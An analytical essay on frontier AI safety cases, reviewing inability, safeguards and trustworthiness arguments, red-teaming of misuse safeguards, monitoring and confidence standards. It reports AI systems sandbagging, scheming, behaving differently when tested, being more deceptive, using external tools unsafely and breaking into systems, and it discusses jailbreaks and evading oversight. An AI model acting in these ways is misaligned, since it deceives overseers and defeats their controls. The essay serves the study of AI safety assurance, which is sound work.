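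A developer can also argue that its model could do harm but consistently will not. Goemans and colleagues call this a trustworthiness argument. The evidence covers the model's training, its behavior in tests that tempt it to misbehave, and its behavior in real use. However, a model that concealed bad intentions might produce much the same evidence.

A developer can also argue that even a model that tried to do harm could not get past the people and systems that watch and confine it.

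Developers usually have to combine these arguments, because a model may be incapable of one kind of harm and quite capable of another.

### An inability case for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), developed a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into claims narrow enough to test.

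They first separate conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, from novel attacks that AI might make possible. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer then tests at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with the least demanding attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is weaker for AI than for people, because an AI system can fail at a task beginners find easy and still do well at one that takes experts years to learn.

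Next, the developer has to make "cannot help" measurable. A non-expert using the system must perform worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker. The tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants search a practice system for a hidden string of characters. A computer can grade the exercises by checking whether the participant found the string. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The developer also needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search, as a basis for setting the pass mark.

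Finally, the developer runs the tests and shows that they drew out the model's full ability. Evaluators should give the model tools, fine-tune it on relevant examples, and keep revising their prompts until further effort brings little gain. Even then, they may underestimate a model that deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. They proposed fine-tuning as a check, because a model would struggle to keep failing after training on correct answers. Developers can no longer assume that models are incapable of sandbagging. In training guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI advised developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express.

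The template also lists defeaters, or possible objections to the safety case, for the developer to answer. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders validate the choice. Another is that a hostile state may have better fine-tuning data than the evaluators. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a conservative threshold, so that the model could improve somewhat after release without gaining a dangerous ability.

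### Why inability arguments are running out

In its early plans for research on safety cases, AISI judged that existing models lacked the capabilities for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough. In 2025, developers began to say that this might not hold for other risks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of its high risk threshold and Anthropic's warning that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic activated those safeguards for its new model in May 2025.

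OpenAI has dropped the inability argument for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026 it determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical cyber level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at that level, so the company would have needed a safeguards argument for Astra even if it had never released the model.

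Anthropic is in a similar position in biology and chemistry, where it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached the company's first threshold.

A developer loses the inability argument when it can no longer show that the model lacks the ability, which may happen well before anyone can show that the model has it. A company whose model has reached one threshold can still argue that it falls short of a higher one, or that it poses little risk in another field. But these arguments need new evidence for each model, and the company must rely on safeguards to address the risks they don't cover.

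OpenAI's response to Astra illustrates the work that an inability argument would have made unnecessary. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it validated its safeguards on smaller ones. It now requires monitoring for all Astra inference that involves tools. Help Net Security reports that the system inspects the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

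### A safeguards case, claim by claim

Clymer and colleagues, who include AISI staff, wrote a full safeguards case for a hypothetical developer. The developer's AI assistant could help a novice (someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. Some of the paper's details refer to making a dangerous pathogen. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, checks users' identities, runs classifiers (smaller models that block harmful questions and answers), and bans users who persist. It also pays people who report jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and patches known ones every 24 hours.

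The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not increase a given class of risk above a threshold T, which the developer expresses as expected harm. Three claims support it:

- **C1.** The assistant can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
- **C2.** While the safeguards stay in place and the company follows its procedures, the risk through that pathway stays below T.
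- **C3.** The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is available.

C1 is itself an inability claim, which the developer supports with experts' assessments of capability tests. These assessments must show that the assistant could not do serious harm by any other route. A safeguards case therefore still depends on an inability argument for every danger the safeguards do not address. If a model is dangerous in several fields, the developer needs separate safeguards evidence for each.

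To support C2, which takes up most of the case, the developer must show that it will correct a dangerous deployment within a month (C2.1), that its tests do not understate the risk now or a month ahead (C2.2), and that the resulting risk estimate is below T (C2.3).

To produce evidence for C2.2, experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole pathway. The developer keeps these requests from the team that builds the safeguards, then pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain useful answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). The results are used to plot a curve for each red team member, showing how the number of requests answered relates to the time spent.

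These curves understate the risk if the red team does not try hard enough, so Clymer and colleagues set out incentives for it. Contractors earn a bonus for raising the risk estimate, hold no shares in the company, and lose their place if they do much worse than their peers. They may use anything that a novice could find or buy. In the main exercise, the developer never bans a red-teamer, but adds time to the score whenever it would have done so. A second team tries to get past the identity checks to measure how long a ban would delay someone.

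#### How far the safeguards reduce harm

To turn these curves into an estimate of harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. Uplift is the extra harm to expect each year because the developer has released the assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

R_post is the expected harm when the assistant is available with its safeguards, and R_none is the expected harm when it is not available at all. Each has the form

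R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time t novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the probability that a novice succeeds after spending that time. Only p differs between the two situations. (The paper's printed formula for R_none uses the curve for an assistant without safeguards. This appears to be a slip, since the paper defines a separate curve for a world without the assistant.)

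The safeguards affect p. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take longer by E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards, which the developer estimates from the red team's results. The model assumes that the novice then has the same chance of success, only later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this model, safeguards prevent harm only by making people give up.

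As an invented example, suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt, and each needs 300 answers, which take 30 days to get without safeguards. All 100 are willing to spend 30 days. Safeguards add 60 days, and only 20 people are willing to spend 90. Without the assistant the work takes 150 days, and 10 people persist that long. If one in twenty of those who finish succeeds, there are 5 successes a year with an unprotected assistant, 1 with safeguards and 0.5 with no assistant. The safeguards cut the uplift from 4.5 successes a year to 0.5, about 89 percent. But if each success killed 1,000 people, the remaining uplift would still be 500 expected deaths a year. The developer has to compare that remaining harm with T, so even a large reduction does not establish the top claim by itself.

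The estimate's accuracy also depends on expert judgments of how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they do not offer a general figure for how much safeguards reduce harm. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this method as one of several.

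#### After release

Evidence that safeguards work goes out of date faster than the evidence in an inability case. A model that fails a test will keep failing it unless someone improves the model or the way they use it, but safeguards can suddenly fail if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing them that works on almost any request. The developer therefore keeps red-teaming the safeguards and updating the estimate after release.

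Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Harm still takes time to rise because novices need time to finish their work. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that can fix or restrict the assistant within one month acts in time.

Cyberattacks could leave much less time. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts on Astra suggests that developers may have to respond much faster. A safety case for a model like Astra could use the structure of this example but could not assume a month to respond.

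#### Where the case is weakest

Two of the claims now look outdated or weak. Under C2.2, the developer must show that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to have goals that lead it to help novices do harm, and that models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first reason still seems sound for this threat. The second was a judgement about the models of early 2025, and a developer could not rely on it now without new tests. They also set aside rare misbehaviour because, they argue, the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm by itself. This is another claim about inability, and OpenAI could hardly make it about cyberattacks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

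C3 has little support. As evidence, the developer cites its own procedures and the judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But a thief who stole the model's weights could run it without classifiers or bans. The case concerns novices, who could not steal the weights themselves but could use a copy leaked by a more capable thief. To support C3, the developer would need evidence about its security.

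C2.1 and C3 also depend on the company's future conduct. If the red team finds a serious jailbreak, the developer must spend money or restrict a product that people are paying for. Goemans and colleagues list developers' strong incentives against shutting down or withdrawing a model as a defeater in their own template. A written policy is weak evidence that a company will act against its interests, particularly if the company can rewrite it. Records of drills would be better evidence, and Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse their responses before release.

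### Evidence that a model behaves well

A trustworthiness argument has no worked example as complete as this, but the claims it needs are becoming clearer. Apollo Research, one of the organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. According to the announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will examine four claims:

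- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke them to do so.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Staff would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The claim about detection supports the two claims about tests and internal use. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace, a clean record would mean only that nobody had noticed anything. OpenAI calls the relevant property monitorability and gives the example of a model that writes out its intention to cheat before it cheats. Monitors can catch such a model more reliably than one that does not. OpenAI's training guidelines advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to write acceptable reasoning and cheat anyway.

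Good behaviour in one version of a model is only limited evidence about the next. According to the interview that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, also sometimes turned to external tools and services when this might be unsafe. A trustworthiness argument made for GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra. Such an argument should therefore cover only one version of a model and lapse when that model is trained further.

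How reliably a model must behave also depends on how many tasks it carries out. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They describe this as an implicit argument about risk reduction. Even after this large reduction, a developer whose model carries out millions of tasks would still have to explain why the remaining cases are harmless or why staff would catch them.

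### What developers have published

No developer has published a document that meets the full description of a safety case, but several have come close. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the safeguards it applied to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule it out. It designed the protections to prevent sustained help with making such weapons, especially through universal jailbreaks, more than to block single facts anyone could look up.

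This is a safeguards argument with a clear scope, and Anthropic backed it with adversarial testing. Clymer and colleagues note that Anthropic had run a bug bounty programme with the same approach to grading as their own example. Participants did not know in advance the answers they were trying to extract, and could submit attempts without penalty. The argument is weak in its objective, which was to show that Anthropic had met its own ASL-3 standard. A reader who accepts this still has to work out why meeting the standard keeps the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues require the top claim to be about an outcome to prevent this problem.

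The top claim in Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, published later in 2025, is about an outcome. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would take misaligned autonomous actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. Because it did not consider these points sufficient, it also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one.

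This report has all four parts. It combines a trustworthiness argument with an inability argument and is clear about the limits of each. A reviewer who rejects one claim can see what depends on it. The main gap in the objective is that "very low" has no agreed meaning, a problem for any developer that has to say how much risk is acceptable.

Anthropic now publishes periodic Risk Reports, which have a broader objective than a safety case because the company also weighs the benefits of its models in them. A company that weighs benefits can conclude that a dangerous model is worth releasing if it thinks the benefits are large enough or that competitors would do the same harm anyway. Each report also covers several models over a period of months, so a reader who wants to know why a particular release was safe enough may have to extract the argument from a document about the whole company.

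Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the clearest inability argument about a model's own behaviour in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They reason that a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it can get round oversight and understands its own situation well enough to plan. They built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and argue that a model that fails them is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm in this way. None of the frontier models they tested showed worrying levels of either ability.

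The objective and the argument are explicit, so other researchers can dispute them. But the researchers tested a group of existing models and did not write a safety case for one product in the setting where Google planned to use it. The argument will also need replacing as models become better at recognising tests and reasoning about their own deployment. Developers will then need evidence that the model behaves well or that safeguards would stop it from misbehaving.

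OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines explain how to produce a safety case for a training run but do not include a completed one. The most detailed account of the procedure is *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Before the run, the team submits its case to several senior managers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. The managers responsible for the run are also accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI suggests including both in their performance reviews.

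A team can build the safety case from three sets of measures that OpenAI recommends. In training, it cleans the data with the help of AI agents and people, and avoids rewarding the model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. It contains the model in restricted environments and attacks those environments itself to find gaps. It also monitors the model's actions and stores the transcripts where nobody can alter them. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Mowshowitz wrote that fully implementing the measures would put companies far ahead of where they are now, but he did not know whether it would be enough.

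| Document | Objective | Argument | Evidence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 report (2025) | Safeguards meet the company's standard; no separate claim about the level of risk | Safeguards, partly explicit | Adversarial testing and descriptions of the safeguards | One model and one class of weapons |
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report (2025) | Very low risk of sabotage that leads to catastrophe | Explicit; combines behaviour, inability and separate routes to harm | Tests, monitoring and expert judgement | One model as Anthropic used it in mid-2025 |
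| Anthropic's Risk Reports (2026) | Benefits justify the remaining risk | Covers several risks and models together | Assessments of models and safeguards | Several models over a period of months |
| Google DeepMind's scheming case (2025) | Model cannot cause severe harm by scheming | Explicit inability argument | Sixteen tests | Several models, with no particular deployment |
| OpenAI's training guidelines (2026) | Training run is safe enough to proceed | Outline for teams to complete | Types of evidence, but no results | Reinforcement learning only |

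Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and Google DeepMind's scheming case come closest to a full safety case. Neither is enough to judge a particular release, because the sabotage report covers only one kind of risk and the scheming case isn't about a specific release.

### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, criticize AI researchers both for writing safety cases after the fact and for the method they use. In other industries, engineers first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk from those they cannot eliminate, and document why they accept the remaining risk.

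The example applies this to chemical and biological weapons. A model knows about such weapons from its training data, and nobody can remove all of that information from such a large dataset. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Since that training is imperfect, the developer adds a further method, and a named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A reader can see from such a record which options the developer considered and why it needed each safeguard. However, the example doesn't estimate how much risk each step removes. A developer could document every decision carefully and still not know whether the result was safe enough, a question Clymer and colleagues at least try to answer with their calculation.

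Feakins and colleagues fault the template by Goemans and colleagues for offering evidence without an argument, but its text does give reasons for how it treats novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues explain that nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer should watch for new attacks, revise the case when one appears, and be able to take the system offline quickly. These reasons support the claim that the developer would respond well to a novel attack, but they do not show that the system poses no unacceptable risk of one. This is an unstated shift from an inability case to a safeguards case, which an explicit argument would have made visible. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the most obvious defeater, which is that harm could spread faster than the developer could respond.

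The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of evidence about risk that engineers gather throughout development. They say Greenblatt's worry applies to "paper safety", in which staff write a document to approve what the company has already decided. Most of the documents that developers have published are more candid than that. Still, a team that first writes down its argument after the model exists can do little except add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back.

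#### Whether a case for training answers it

OpenAI's guidelines address part of the complaint about timing. Because managers can veto a run before it starts, the team has to justify its plans while it can still change them. Some of the measures remove causes of bad behaviour instead of catching the results. Repairing a task that rewards cheating, for example, prevents the model from learning to cheat there, much as an engineer eliminates a hazard. OpenAI also wants companies to be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs, such as to generate training data or grade other models. Feakins and colleagues would recognise this as attention to a system's whole life, which the published templates for deployment barely cover.

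By the time reinforcement learning starts, though, the company has already chosen the model's architecture and most of its training data. Feakins and colleagues give two examples of earlier decisions that belong in a safety case: changing the initial training to limit knowledge of dangerous weapons, and considering whether a more capable architecture is worth having if its reasoning is harder to follow. A company that starts its safety case at reinforcement learning can record those decisions but cannot easily reverse them.

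They also object to splitting a safety case by stage, as in the separate "pretraining safety case" proposed by Hilton and colleagues at AISI, because the steps of development affect one another. A case for training alone has the same problem. OpenAI says that it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has broader access. Managers could therefore reasonably approve a training run that might produce a badly behaved model, because the sandbox would contain it. The people who later review the model for release would then have to deal with any bad behaviour without the sandbox.

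The objection goes too far if it rules out separate cases for separate decisions. British nuclear inspectors expect a satisfactory case before each major stage of a project, and this is accepted practice. But each case should build on the one before. OpenAI says that it evaluates both the model and its safeguards in the reviews it now requires before internal and external deployment. Apollo's claim that training gave the models no incentive to subvert safeguards would link the cases directly, because evidence from training would support a decision about use. OpenAI has not said that reviewers of a release must read the case for the training run, or that finding a defeater would reopen it. Requiring both would meet much of the objection with little extra work.

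## What "safe enough" means and how sure a developer can be

A developer that promises to deploy a model only with an adequate safety case must still decide how much risk it will accept and how confident it must be that the real risk is no higher. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage addressed both in words rather than numbers, describing the risk as very low and confidence in the supporting claims as moderate.

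Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a weather forecast to distinguish a claim from confidence in that claim. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and her record shows that such predictions are wrong one time in twenty, we can be 95 percent confident in her prediction. Likewise, a developer may claim that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million a year, and a reviewer can still ask how likely that claim is to be wrong.

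A developer can be more confident in a weaker safety claim. It would struggle to support a claim that its system poses no cyber risk at all, but could more easily show that losses above a stated sum have at most a stated probability. A commitment that fixes only the safety claim or only the required confidence lets the developer adjust the other.

Doubt about the argument can also matter more than the risk that the argument describes. Let c be the probability that the argument is sound, r₁ the yearly risk if it is, and r₂ the yearly risk if it is not. The overall risk is then

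c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₂

Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in ten million a year, is 95 percent sure of its argument, and thinks the risk would be one in a thousand a year if the argument failed. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000 a year. That is about 500 times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong.

### Setting the level of risk

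The simplest standard is an absolute probability, such as the one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues offer in their sketch, though only as an illustration. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt would require a company to keep the total existential risk it causes over its lifetime (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) below 0.25 percent. Spread over 25 years, that is one in 10,000 a year, which is a thousand times looser than the figure in the sketch and applies to a far worse outcome. He bases this limit on weighing the risk from AI against what people lose by waiting, including deaths from old age, and he has some sympathy for a figure of 1 percent. Both numbers depend on value judgements that safety engineers cannot make for the public.

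The total risk under an absolute limit also depends on whether the limit applies to each company or to the whole industry. If each of ten companies is allowed to cause a 0.25 percent risk, the total could approach 2.5 percent. Greenblatt would prefer a single risk budget for the whole industry, and suggests that a company acting alone could estimate its share of the industry and accept the same share of the budget.

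Developers can instead measure the risk they add to what already exists, as with the uplift in Clymer and colleagues' example. This measures what a release decision changes, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose ten companies release similar models, any one of which would give an attacker all the help he needs. Each company can truthfully argue that withdrawing its model would change nothing, although together the companies cause all of the risk. A fixed baseline prevents this. In its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares a model's help with what a team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases by competitors do not make the model look safer.

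British law offers a third approach. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts have interpreted this as requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Applying this test doesn't require a precise estimate of the remaining risk, and the test gets stricter as safeguards get cheaper. For example, after OpenAI accepted an estimated 20 percent increase in computing costs to monitor Astra, a rival would find it harder to argue that such monitoring was impracticable. But a company could take every reasonable precaution and still have a dangerous model. British regulators therefore combine the test with an upper limit, above which they treat a risk as intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances.

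Verbal grades such as "very low" are the easiest standard to adopt, and they avoid false precision when nobody can calculate the risk. But one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, without either noticing that they disagree. A company could keep the words and publish the range of probabilities it means by each grade.

### The standards in current policies

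No developer in the table below has published a maximum probability of catastrophe or a required level of confidence. Most use capability thresholds in place of a risk limit and otherwise describe acceptable risk only with an adjective.

| Policy | How it sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Verbal and relative to benefits; added risk in its recommendations for the industry |
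| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) | Verbal: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Verbal: a governance body finds the safety case adequate |
| Meta | Added risk: what the model would "uniquely enable" |
| Microsoft | Verbal grades from low to critical for each capability |
| Amazon | Verbal: "appropriate safeguards" |
| xAI | Numerical limits on behaviour in tests, which it "may" use |
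| EU Code of Practice | The company's own risk tiers, with a safety margin |

Anthropic's policy combines several standards. Its Risk Reports weigh the remaining risk against the benefits, and the company has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties require the company to disclose when it relies on its small contribution to justify going ahead, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify this way.

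Anthropic recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it puts no number on the confidence required or the added risk allowed. It says that it cannot yet specify in detail what evidence would be enough, and concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act requires companies that sign it to define risk tiers, mostly by capability, and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a company might do this. One of its tiers covers a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these definitions, and METR does not claim that its example would reduce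 risk to an acceptable level. The Code also requires companies to apply a safety margin that reflects their uncertainty. A developer whose tests may have missed some of a model's ability would have to act as if the model were more capable than it appeared. The developer decides how large the margin should be.

The Code also allows comparisons with existing models. In METR's example, a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable existing one can skip some outside evaluation and periodic reassessment.

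### What testing alone can establish

A developer that adopted a numerical limit would need evidence of the same order, and tests rarely provide it. Suppose that a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, the developer needs a run long enough that a system failing at rate p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of completing it:

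(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 4,700 attempts in total.

Buhl and colleagues' limit of 10⁻⁷ applies to one year of the system in use, so each trial lasts a year. The developer would need about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe. Running millions of copies for a few weeks would not provide this evidence, because the copies share the same weights and safeguards, and an attacker who finds a way past the safeguards on one can use it on the rest. The trials would also have to resemble real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and attackers choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure rather than random ones.

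A developer can argue for a much lower figure by combining safeguards. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail and each fails once in 1,000 attempts, multiplying the rates gives one in a billion. The developer could support each rate with about 3,000 trials without a failure. But it can multiply the rates only if the safeguards fail independently, which is hard to show when one clever model or one published jailbreak might defeat all three.

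In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, an online post whose author emailed safety case researchers, Joshua Clymer gives an example of correlated failure. A model might have a flaw too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to appear in deployment. If an argument turned one copy of the model against people, that copy could repeat the argument to the others. Clymer expects developers to need a mix of models with unrelated flaws. He says he was thinking about this problem only because he was trying to construct a comprehensive safety case.

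### How doubts add up

Most safety cases need several claims to be true at once. Suppose a top claim depends on four claims, and the developer is 95 percent confident in each. If the claims are independent, its confidence in all four is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or about 81 percent. In the worst case, no two of the doubts overlap, and confidence falls to 1 − (4 × 0.05), or 80 percent. If the four claims could only fail together, confidence would stay at 95 percent, but a developer would have to show that.

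Barrett and colleagues apply both calculations, which they call the product and sum of doubts methods, to a fragment of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. (They describe the worst case as one with independent doubts, but the formula requires doubts that cannot occur together.) The fragment's main claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take its system offline within seven days. This rests on the claims that monitoring detects new attacks within one day, that staff revise the safety case within another five, and that they can take the system offline within one more.

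For illustration, the researchers assume confidence levels of 60, 90 and 80 percent in these claims, given the evidence. They also allow for doubt about the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims and the claims to the conclusion. The product method then gives about 20 percent confidence in the fragment. The sum-of-doubts method gives a figure below zero, which they round up to zero. Reaching 95 percent confidence in the fragment would require about 99.3 percent in each of its seven components, and the full safety case contains many more.

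Calculating these numbers requires a probability for every claim at the bottom of the argument. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method that uses language models in place of experts. The models estimate a probability, compare reasons and revise their answers. Other people can rerun the procedure and read the reasoning, an advantage over a number from a private meeting. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

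The method of combining the numbers has problems too. Monitoring, revising the case and shutting down the system may all depend on the same staff and budget, in which case the claims about them are not independent. A developer that breaks its argument into more steps gets a lower score, even if the extra steps make the reasoning more thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the underlying approach, Assurance 2.0, let assessors adjust the results by hand to allow for this. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare. More sophisticated methods, such as Bayesian networks, can represent dependence between claims but require more estimates, each of which needs its own justification.

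New kinds of attack are another difficulty. If someone doubts that monitoring would catch them, the developer has to estimate how much harm an undetected attack would do, and it cannot predict that for attacks nobody has imagined.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend calculating confidence mainly for less critical systems and treating absolute figures with caution. Assessors first check whether the argument is logically sound. Any specific doubt about the argument, called a defeater, leaves the top claim unsupported until the developer refutes it, fixes the problem, or explicitly accepts the remaining doubt. A developer could adopt this rule for defeaters now. A commitment to reach 95 percent confidence would tempt staff to adjust their estimates until they reached 95. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest claims. Barrett and colleagues suggest first investigating the defeaters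 that are likely to be right, would most damage the argument, and are easy to check.

Standards for car electronics and aircraft software prescribe how much assurance work each level of danger requires, so developers in those industries do not have to work all this out themselves. Frontier AI has no such standard, and UK AISI warned against expecting high confidence from its 2024 safety case sketches.

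### Greenblatt's argument that companies will fall short

In a 2025 essay, Greenblatt supposes that a company builds, within four years, an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. He gives the company a less than 20 percent chance of making high-assurance safety cases that keep the AI's lifetime existential risk below 0.25 percent. He also thinks that no company is likely to hold back such a system merely because it cannot make that case.

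Greenblatt's argument starts with security. He thinks a high-assurance case would very likely require a company to protect its model weights against the best-resourced state hackers, which the research organisation RAND calls SL5 security. He thinks no company is likely to manage this within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity. Anthropic's recommendations partly support his view. Even for models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4, one level lower, and it treats protection against the best-resourced attackers as a "moonshot" research project. It also suggests a way to ease the requirement. A company would not have to treat another developer or a state as a threat to its weights if both were subject to a credible safety regime, but no such regime exists yet.

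The next premise is that nobody will be able to rule out scheming. Greenblatt considers scheming reasonably likely to begin with. He gives about a 15 percent chance to an optimistic outcome in which the model's architecture, behaviour and related experiments all look reassuring. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at about 3 percent. Lowering that to 0.25 percent would take additional evidence about 13 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is not. He doubts that measures to contain a scheming model would reliably provide that much evidence, or that a breakthrough in understanding models' inner workings will arrive in time.

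Greenblatt also distinguishes an 80 percent chance that a system is safe from being very sure of its safety in 80 percent of cases. With only the first, a developer may have no way to tell whether its own model is one of the safe ones. The starting probability matters a great deal and experts disagree about it, so he specifies that he means the estimates of senior safety researchers in companies and governments whose views he expects to be close to his own. Any company that commits to a numerical limit would also have to decide whose estimates to use, which depends partly on who reviews the case.

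Clymer agrees with much of this, but thinks companies can already provide high assurance against people who misuse current models to make chemical and biological weapons, citing thousands of hours of attempts to get past Anthropic's safeguards. He expects no high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, because researchers have little agreement on how to justify safety and cannot learn by trial and error.

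Clymer nevertheless believes that developers could become more than 90 percent confident, perhaps more than 95 percent, with a couple of years of careful work. They would start with a system they had good reason to trust on a limited range of tasks, have it help build and check a slightly more capable one, and repeat this until they reached superintelligence. The reliabilities of the steps multiply, as they do for combined claims, so if each step is 99 percent reliable and failures are independent, ten steps together are about 90 percent reliable. Clymer and Greenblatt differ mainly over how much risk is acceptable. Clymer's hope is compatible with Greenblatt's conclusion, since a 5 percent chance of disaster is twenty times Greenblatt's limit.

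A natural reply to Greenblatt is that AI will also speed up safety research. His optimistic estimate is one year of research at three times the normal speed and one at ten times, with half the gain lost to delays and other friction, which adds about six years' worth of work. But about five of those years come from the faster systems, and a company would first have to show that those systems were not sabotaging the research. This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on AI to write its own safety case, though it is weaker where people can check the work more easily than they can do it.

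#### Whether companies would wait

Greenblatt argues that companies will not stop because a pause long enough to reach high assurance would last many years and destroy their competitive position. He adds that a relatively responsible company often should not pause, because it could use its models to reduce the risk from others. He expects leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way. This makes the argument seriously flawed as advice, because almost every company can believe it is the responsible one.

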